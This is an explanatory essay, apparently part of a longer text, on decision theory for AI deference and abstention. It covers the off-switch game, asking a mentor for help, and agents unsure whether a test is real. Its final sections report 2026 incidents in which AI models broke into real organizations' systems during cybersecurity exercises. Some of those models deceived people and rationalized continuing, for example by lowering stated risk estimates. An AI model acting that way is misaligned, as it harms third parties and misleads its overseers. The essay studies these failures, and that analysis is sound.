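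Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with simpler ones, including a rule that raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds. They report that the learned policy improved exploration, raised fewer unnecessary alerts, and helped novices without making experts perform worse. The results concern efficiency more than safety, because the training reward is mostly for exploring new ground. Any measurable progress after an operator steps in earns more than 6 points, while a step of progress without help earns 1. A designer who copied this reward for a different task might therefore get a robot that asks for help too often.

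### The off-switch game

An owner can also hold a veto that the agent is able to bypass. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave that veto in place. The robot is considering an action with utility $U$ for its owner. It can act at once and bypass her veto, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

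If she allows an action of utility $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}$$

A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action exactly when it isn't harmful. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting, $\Delta$, is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative. They note that the proof has the same form as Good's theorem on free evidence. In the directory case at $p=0.03$, with deletion as the action, the value of a perfect check is $\Delta=9.7-6.7=3.0$.

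This is an argument that uncertainty favors deferring, and it needs several premises.

For deferral to work, the robot must be trying to maximize the human's utility. If its designers instead rewarded it with 10 points for every directory it cleared, regardless of who needed the files, it would expect 10 points from deleting a directory at once and 9.7 from waiting for the decision of an owner who never makes mistakes, so it would delete the directory without waiting for her.

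The robot must also be uncertain whether the action is good for its owner. A robot that is certain the directory is temporary expects 10 whether it acts at once or waits for a rational owner to decide, so it has no reason to prefer either. If there is any chance that she will refuse by mistake, it expects more from acting without her. Because it gives no probability to the directory being shared, it treats any refusal as a mistake. This is the most worrying limitation, because an off switch matters most when a robot is confident and wrong.

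Her response must depend on how good the action is. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would earn some fraction of $\mathbb E[U]$, which can't beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta=10$, the owner allows deletion in 73% of temporary cases and almost never in shared ones. Waiting is worth 7.1, so the robot still waits. The robot switches from waiting to acting at a $\beta$ of about 12.4. With $\beta=20$, the owner allows deletion in 62% of temporary cases and 0.7% of shared ones, and waiting is worth only 6.0. The robot bypasses her, even though she would prevent nearly every harmful deletion, because she would also block too many useful ones.

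Sometimes a machine is clearly right to act without deferring to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car can determine the right action and the toddler can't.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot made too uncertain, in order to secure its deference, would keep waiting for approval and be too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from it. If she is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch working. The owner with $\beta=20$ shows that it isn't sufficient.

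### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal, but each sees something the other doesn't.

In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works properly on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

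| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. On version 1.0, the person faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she approves. The overall average is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The legacy code earns +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, which earns 0, and approves on version 2.0, which earns +5. The average is $(3-1+0+5)/4=7/4$. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies, so a cooperative assistant working for a rational person sometimes has a reason to act without asking her.

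If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. Similarly, some optimal policy has the assistant always wait if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and some optimal policy has it never wait if she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't.

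Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Letting the assistant send a limited message can have the same effect. Better information for either side never lowers the best achievable payoff, so a designer who looked only at payoffs wouldn't notice the loss of oversight.

These results assume a single decision and free human feedback. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions of the original game also depend on free feedback. In the directory case, the agent would bypass even a perfect owner if asking reduced the payoff by more than 3.0.

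### Asking for help when mistakes are irreparable

An agent making a long series of decisions could ask about everything and never become independent. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent eventually stops asking its mentor, but they don't prove how soon, and the agent must compute a Bayesian posterior over possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid computing the posterior and prove rates at which the agent's requests for help become less frequent.

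At each of $T$ steps, their agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps. The agent never observes a payoff, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

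$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach 0 as $T$ grows, along with the fraction of steps on which the agent asks.

To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between them. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs:

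$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

This assumption alone isn't enough. If the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to 0, the worst-case regret provably goes to 1. This means the mentor can be certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections between 0 and 1, $L=1$, and a million inputs fall evenly among them. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. About 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Each wrong guess has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance that none of them causes one is about 1 in 77,000.

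The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "delete the directory if it is older than some age" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for one directory, but no such rule deletes the younger of two directories and keeps the older.

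An adversary who chooses each input precisely can still defeat a learner here by always picking an age in the range that the learner hasn't settled. Plaut and colleagues therefore require either that the VC dimension is finite and the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, or that a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite. The second condition limits the mistakes that even such an adversary can force.

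Under either condition, their algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how often it chooses the wrong action. Before following a policy's proposal, it also checks whether the mentor has taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and asks the mentor if not. This limits the danger of each remaining mistake.

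For inputs described by $n$ numbers, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. To halve how often it asks, the agent needs 64 times as many steps when $n=1$ and about 4 trillion times as many when $n=10$. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same has no regret.

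Most jobs require more than avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward in an environment where some states can't be left. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

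Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because it does as well as anyone can from there. The 2025 paper instead runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret grows with every step. One wrong move can therefore lose almost $T$ points, and the total risk of such moves has to approach 0 for the average loss to vanish. Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with the earlier guarantee against catastrophe has this property. Both the total regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as

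$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

which is slower than $T$, so the average regret and the rate of asking both go to 0. The mentor needn't be optimal, and the number of possible states can be infinite.

Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. With $n=10$, halving the rate of asking takes about 4 million times as many steps. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and it assumes the agent observes the full state.

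That last assumption, that the mentor's choice depends only on what the agent can see, doesn't hold in the directory case as it stands. An owner who remembers which directories her colleagues use may say "delete" for one directory and "leave" for another that looks identical to the agent. Her past answers are then an unreliable guide to the next directory, however similar it looks, and the theorem doesn't apply.

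### Advisors who are harmless but too slow

Vanessa Kosoy, who later helped develop infra-Bayesianism, gave an earlier guarantee in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Irreversible mistakes, which she calls *traps*, prevent an agent from guaranteeing low regret even when it knows its environment is one of a finite number of candidates. Her agent can let an advisor choose individual actions, and she proves a regret bound for a finite number of candidate environments, each with finitely many states.

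The advisor must never take an action that loses long-term value, and must have some chance of taking the best action. It can still be quite incompetent, for example by choosing at random among ten safe actions, only one of which achieves much. The agent watches the advisor, learns which actions are safe, and uses its model of the environment to choose the best of them. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its performance approaches the best possible, which may be far better than the advisor's. The 2025 theorem guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor, but it doesn't require a finite list of environments or a Bayesian posterior.

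Kosoy's condition becomes very demanding if a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose the faulty program that fills the disk could crash the computer at any moment. Every minute of delay then loses some expected value, so an advisor can avoid losing value only by starting to fix the problem at once and doing it perfectly. An owner who never touches anything dangerous, but takes all night to find the program, doesn't meet the condition. If the owner could already fix the problem that well, there would be little reason to build the agent.

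Kosoy therefore proposed a weaker condition. A state is safe if someone has dealt with the threat and dangerous if the threat remains. The advisor must meet the original standard in safe states. In dangerous states it may lose some value at each step, through delay or an occasional mistake, but it must still have some chance of taking the right action.

In her example, someone has to enter a secret string of $n$ zeros and ones to stop a catastrophe that has a $1/n^5$ chance of happening at each step. Confirming a wrong string is fatal. The advisor sometimes confirms the right string when it is on the screen and almost never confirms a wrong one, but it types at random. With $n=30$, it would need about a billion steps to find the string, and each step has a 1 in 24 million chance of catastrophe, so the advisor would almost certainly fail.

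The agent has a short list of candidate strings. It can type one in 30 steps, with a risk of about 1 in 800,000, and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it. Neither could do this safely alone, because the agent doesn't know which candidate is right and the advisor can't search fast enough. Kosoy proves that as $n$ grows, the agent's probability of catastrophe approaches 0 while the advisor's approaches 1. The bound on the agent's probability shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so doubling the length of the string lowers the bound by about 16%.

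### Language-model agents that may stop or ask

A typical language-model agent has no explicit way to abstain. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) argues that such agents become safer if they quit selectively. The paper's baseline agent receives a list of tools and an instruction to produce either its next action or a final answer for the user. It could decline the task in its final answer, but its instructions don't mention that option. An agent that follows them literally will keep choosing actions until it thinks it has finished.

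Experiments on quitting need to measure completed tasks as well as harm, because an agent that always quits does no damage and no work.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking the user by also trying the alternatives. They saved the state of a simulated tool-using task at 1,036 decision points. From each saved state, they ran every permitted kind of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. After that step, the agent continued as usual. This produced 3,115 outcomes, which ordinary records can't provide because they include only what happened after the action the agent took.

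They scored each outcome by task success, with deductions for the interaction and for any *critical error* (an irreversible action without the required authorization). They then trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict these scores and choose the kind of action for another language model. They compared it with simpler rules on held-out tasks from the same collection. The numbers below are average scores relative to the best single kind of action for each set of tasks.

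| Rule | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| SURE-Act | +0.009 |
| Threshold on stated confidence, adjusted for costs | +0.002 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Threshold on stated confidence alone | −0.011 |
| Random permitted action | −0.063 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
| Always make the irreversible change, if permitted | −0.210 |

Always asking did much worse than choosing at random, and always committing did worst. Adjusting the confidence threshold for costs helped, as Chow's reasoning would predict, but only very slightly. SURE-Act's advantage is uncertain, because when Liu and colleagues allowed for similarities between related tasks, the range of plausible differences from the simpler rules included zero.

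The results were clearer on whole tasks. When SURE-Act chose the kind of action throughout, it overrode the original agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark's overall score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then made it return control to the original agent for the rest of the task once it had chosen the same kind of action three times in a row. With this change, it intervened at about a fifth of decision points and scored 0.034 higher than the original agent. On unfamiliar types of task, the gains were between 0.022 and 0.058 for three sizes of language model, although the results for two of the three were also compatible with no gain. Two rules adapted from other systems intervened at every decision point, lengthened tasks by about half a turn on average, and scored roughly 0.15 lower than SURE-Act.

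These gains did not make the agent safer. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation where Liu and colleagues report them separately, and the researchers describe their result as one about competence. The penalties may be part of the reason. In the training settings they list, a critical error counts as much as one failed task, so a controller could accept one more unauthorized action for one more success. In the directory table, by contrast, destroying shared work counts ten times as much as a successful deletion.

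The outcomes from the saved states also suggest that asking the user once gives little protection. Critical errors occurred in 4.3% of the branches that began by asking the user and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible change. The comparison is rough, because irreversible changes were possible at only about a fifth of the decision points. After asking, the agent could continue as before and still take an unauthorized action a few steps later.

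## When the agent cannot tell whether its situation is real

Developers often test software agents on staged computers with invented files and users, and try to make these look real. An agent that has to clear a directory may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone needs the files, let alone who.

We can treat this doubt as a decision with two possible worlds: "exercise", where the files and their owners are made up, and "real", where they exist. Let $p$ now be the probability that the situation is real, and suppose the agent can either go ahead with a drastic action or stop.

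### Worlds that make no difference

There is a simple argument that the agent should act as if the situation is real, however unlikely that is. The difference in expected utility between the two actions is

$$(1-p)\,\big[u(\text{go},\text{exercise})-u(\text{stop},\text{exercise})\big]+p\,\big[u(\text{go},\text{real})-u(\text{stop},\text{real})\big]$$

If nothing the agent does in an exercise matters to anyone, the first bracket is zero. The sign of the total then depends only on the second bracket. It is the same at $p=0.9$ as at one in a million, so the agent doesn't have to estimate $p$ as long as it isn't zero. Savage's postulate P2 gives the same result, because under it an agent comparing two actions ignores any world in which they turn out equally well.

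An agent that acts as if its situation is real should do whatever would be best in reality, which may be bold rather than cautious. For example, if a faulty program is about to crash a computer and deleting its output would prevent that, the agent should delete the output.

### What a choice can change in an exercise

An agent's choices matter even in an exercise, because they affect what the testers learn from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Incident Report* that it tests models with some safety filters off to find out the most they can do. If an agent stops halfway through such a test, it looks less capable than it is, and people may prepare too little for what it can do.

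Suppose that stopping in an exercise loses $g$ points in this way, and that going ahead in reality loses 100. The agent should go ahead only when $g(1-p)>100p$, which means

$$p<\frac{g}{100+g}$$

| Loss from stopping in an exercise | Go ahead only if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | never go ahead |
| 1 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.5 |

With $g=10$, the threshold is 1/11. Even with a tiny $g$, the agent has to estimate $p$ after all, although it can still accept very little risk. An agent that went ahead only if the action was safe in every retained world would stop as long as "real" was one of them, whatever the value of $g$.

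A task score is a doubtful reason to go ahead, because points for finishing an exercise benefit nobody unless someone uses the result. But an agent that has learned to pursue scores will still count them as a gain, so it will favor going ahead even when holding off would be just as good for everyone else.

Some exercises test whether an agent stops at a boundary. If the agent goes ahead because it has guessed that nothing is real, the testers cannot tell what it would do outside the test. An agent that stops whenever it would in reality gives them accurate information, so stopping may be the better action whether the situation is real or a test of this kind.

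### Evidence that the situation is real

In the case with a gain of 10 in an exercise and a loss of 100 in reality, going ahead has an expected utility of 8.9 if 1% of situations like this one are real. Suppose the agent then finds evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in a real situation than in an exercise. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the situation is real go from 1:99 to 100:99, so $p$ is now about 50%. Going ahead now has an expected utility of about −45, so the agent should stop.

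Much weaker evidence would have been enough. If the finding had been only ten times as likely in a real situation as in an unreal one, $p$ would have risen to 10/109, or about 9.2%, which is just above 1/11.

The agent can often also check whether its situation is real before it acts. At $p=0.05$, going ahead has an expected utility of 4.5, which is better than stopping. If the agent could first ask the person who set the task and get a reliable answer, its expected utility would be 9.5. The answer is therefore worth up to 5 points, half of what the agent would gain by finishing an exercise.

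How strongly a detail suggests that a situation is real depends on how likely it would be to appear in an exercise. Testers try to make staged systems realistic, so a convincing login page is weak evidence either way. An unexpected response from an outside company is much stronger evidence that the situation is real, because testers could hardly have staged it.

An agent can also defeat this reasoning by inventing a hypothesis that predicts the same evidence as the real situation. A perfect copy of the whole internet, for example, would look exactly like the real one, so no evidence could distinguish them. The agent then has to rely on its prior, which should strongly favor the real internet because almost nobody could build such a copy. If the agent thinks of the copy only after the evidence has started to look real, and then gives it most of the probability, it can no longer find out that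 it is wrong.

### One act or a policy for every case

So far we have judged one choice at a time. A designer might prefer to judge the agent's policy over all the exercises and real cases it will meet.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are real and the rest are exercises, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the real cases and 0.9% of the exercises. An agent that always goes ahead scores 8,900, and one that always stops scores 0. An agent that stops only when it sees the sign needlessly stops about 9 exercises but avoids 9 of the 10 real disasters, so it scores about 9,711. Judging each act separately leads to the same behavior, since the probability $p$ that a case is real is about 50% with the sign and 0.1% without it.

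The two approaches can lead to different choices when the agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave the standard example in 1997. An absent-minded driver on a motorway wants to take the second exit, which leads home and is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere unpleasant and is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when the driver reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

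If he has to do the same thing at every exit, his best plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. But when he arrives at an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off seems to be worth 2. He has learned nothing he didn't expect when he made the plan. If he follows this reasoning, he will turn off at the first exit every time and get 0.

He can do better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability $q$ at each exit, his expected payoff is $4q(1-q)+q^2$, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at $q=2/3$. In the same year, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry pointed out that the driver controls only his choice at the exit he is at. If he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, turning off and driving on are equally good at this one, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

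We can adapt this to exercises. Suppose an agent first faces an exercise. If it goes ahead there, its developers put it to work, and it meets a real case that looks identical. It has no memory of the exercise. Going ahead earns 10 in the exercise and loses 100 in reality, and stopping earns nothing and ends the run. If the agent goes ahead with probability $q$ each time, it can expect

$$10q-100q^2$$

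The best value of $q$ is 0.05, which gives 0.25. So the best policy is to stop 95% of the time, and stopping every time is nearly as good.

An agent whose policy is always to stop never reaches the real case, so whenever it faces the choice, it can be sure it is in the exercise. Judging this one act alone, it sees that going ahead gains 10 points at no risk, so it goes ahead. It then reaches the real case, reasons the same way, and loses 100 points. It could be sure it was in the exercise only because it would always stop, which is no longer true once it treats that certainty as a reason to go ahead.

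### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several organizations reported that AI models had acted against real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three such incidents, covering six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each incident, the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional scenario, and its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had given it internet access, and it got into a real organization's systems.

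The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. An internal research model decided late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

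One of Mythos 5's reasons was that the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. But it was 2026, so a real computer would have shown the same year.

A later review, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

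These incidents were rare enough that a model had some reason to start out confident that its situation was not real. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A model using that rate as its prior would have needed evidence about 2,350 times more likely in reality to reach the threshold of 1/11. Four independent signs, each ten times more likely in reality, would have been more than enough. The true prior may also have been higher, since a model could have had internet access without breaking into anything.

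Google reported a similar case. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google's Gemini model accessed protected systems at three real companies in May, mistaking them for authorized targets. Google said the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google also said it did not regard the behavior as misalignment. The firm that ran the tests said someone had mistakenly given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain.

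AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they caused harm. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

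AISI is still unsure at what point the agents realized that their actions had effects outside the exercise, and how far they took the whole scenario to be invented. The agents' attempts to deceive people don't settle this, because an agent that thought those people were characters in the test might also have tried to deceive them.

These cases also show a problem with how we defined the two worlds. The models were right that they were in an exercise, but the organizations they reached were real. The important question was whether an action would affect anyone outside the exercise. A model can be certain that it is being tested without knowing whether a particular server belongs to the test.

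### Errors of belief and errors of decision

An agent that harms someone in this way may have underestimated how likely it was, given the evidence, that the target was real, or it may have gone ahead even though its own estimate was high enough that it should have stopped. Better evidence helps with the first mistake but may not help with the second.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on the models' own statements. By then its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether the models would act differently.

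| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Said more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
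| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Went on engaging with the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction not to access the target | Fell to 0% |

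The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and its main error was concluding that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with only 31% for the research model during the run. Once the research model accepted that a target was real, it left that target alone, but it then looked for others that might be simulated.

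The July account said, encouragingly, that the research model had stopped without prompting, but it rarely did so when Anthropic replayed the same moment. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is better evidence than one stop, but we would need similar replays to know how often Gemini would stop.

Opus 4.7 was mostly right about the facts. When asked, it usually said that the company was real, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The analysis therefore needs a third possibility, that the target is real and its owner has given permission. When researchers asked the model to assign probabilities, it gave an average of 27% to a target built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If going ahead gains 10 in the first two cases and loses 100 in the third,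 its expected utility is about −18, so by its own figures Opus 4.7 should have stopped. This isn't conclusive, because the model had not asked itself these questions during the run, and Anthropic found that the wording of such questions affected the answers.

Mythos 5 seems to have made both mistakes. Separate copies of the model judged that 79% of what it had seen came from real systems, but during the run it clearly recognized this only three times. It read most of the rest as part of the simulation. When security scanners reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted actors.

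But correcting the belief had little effect on the model's behavior. At one point in the transcript, added evidence raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. Going ahead in a single replay after saying this needn't be irrational, because "might be real" could mean a probability below 1/11. It is harder to explain why the model's behavior barely changed across replays when its statements changed so much.

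Sometimes the model seemed to adjust its stated probability to fit its decision. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway. Even the lower figure would have done little to justify continuing. If the loss in reality were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent should stop whenever the chance that the target is real is above about 1%. More generally, when Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

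The agent must also be able to end the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's system. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

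Training may encourage models to mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That conclusion would usually be correct during training. Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless actions in about 0.025% of training episodes.

Testing whether newer models have improved is difficult for the same reason. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results therefore can't show how often those models would take such actions in a real environment that they mistook for a simulation.

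*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Anthropic hopes that a model will usually have "such a thorough understanding of its situation" that it could work out any necessary rules itself. In these incidents, the models often lacked that understanding. A rule such as "touch only the systems named in the task" has the advantage that a model can follow it without knowing what is real.

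But a model can also become less likely to follow a rule as it takes more turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder of this kind into the Mythos 5 transcript just before harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it.
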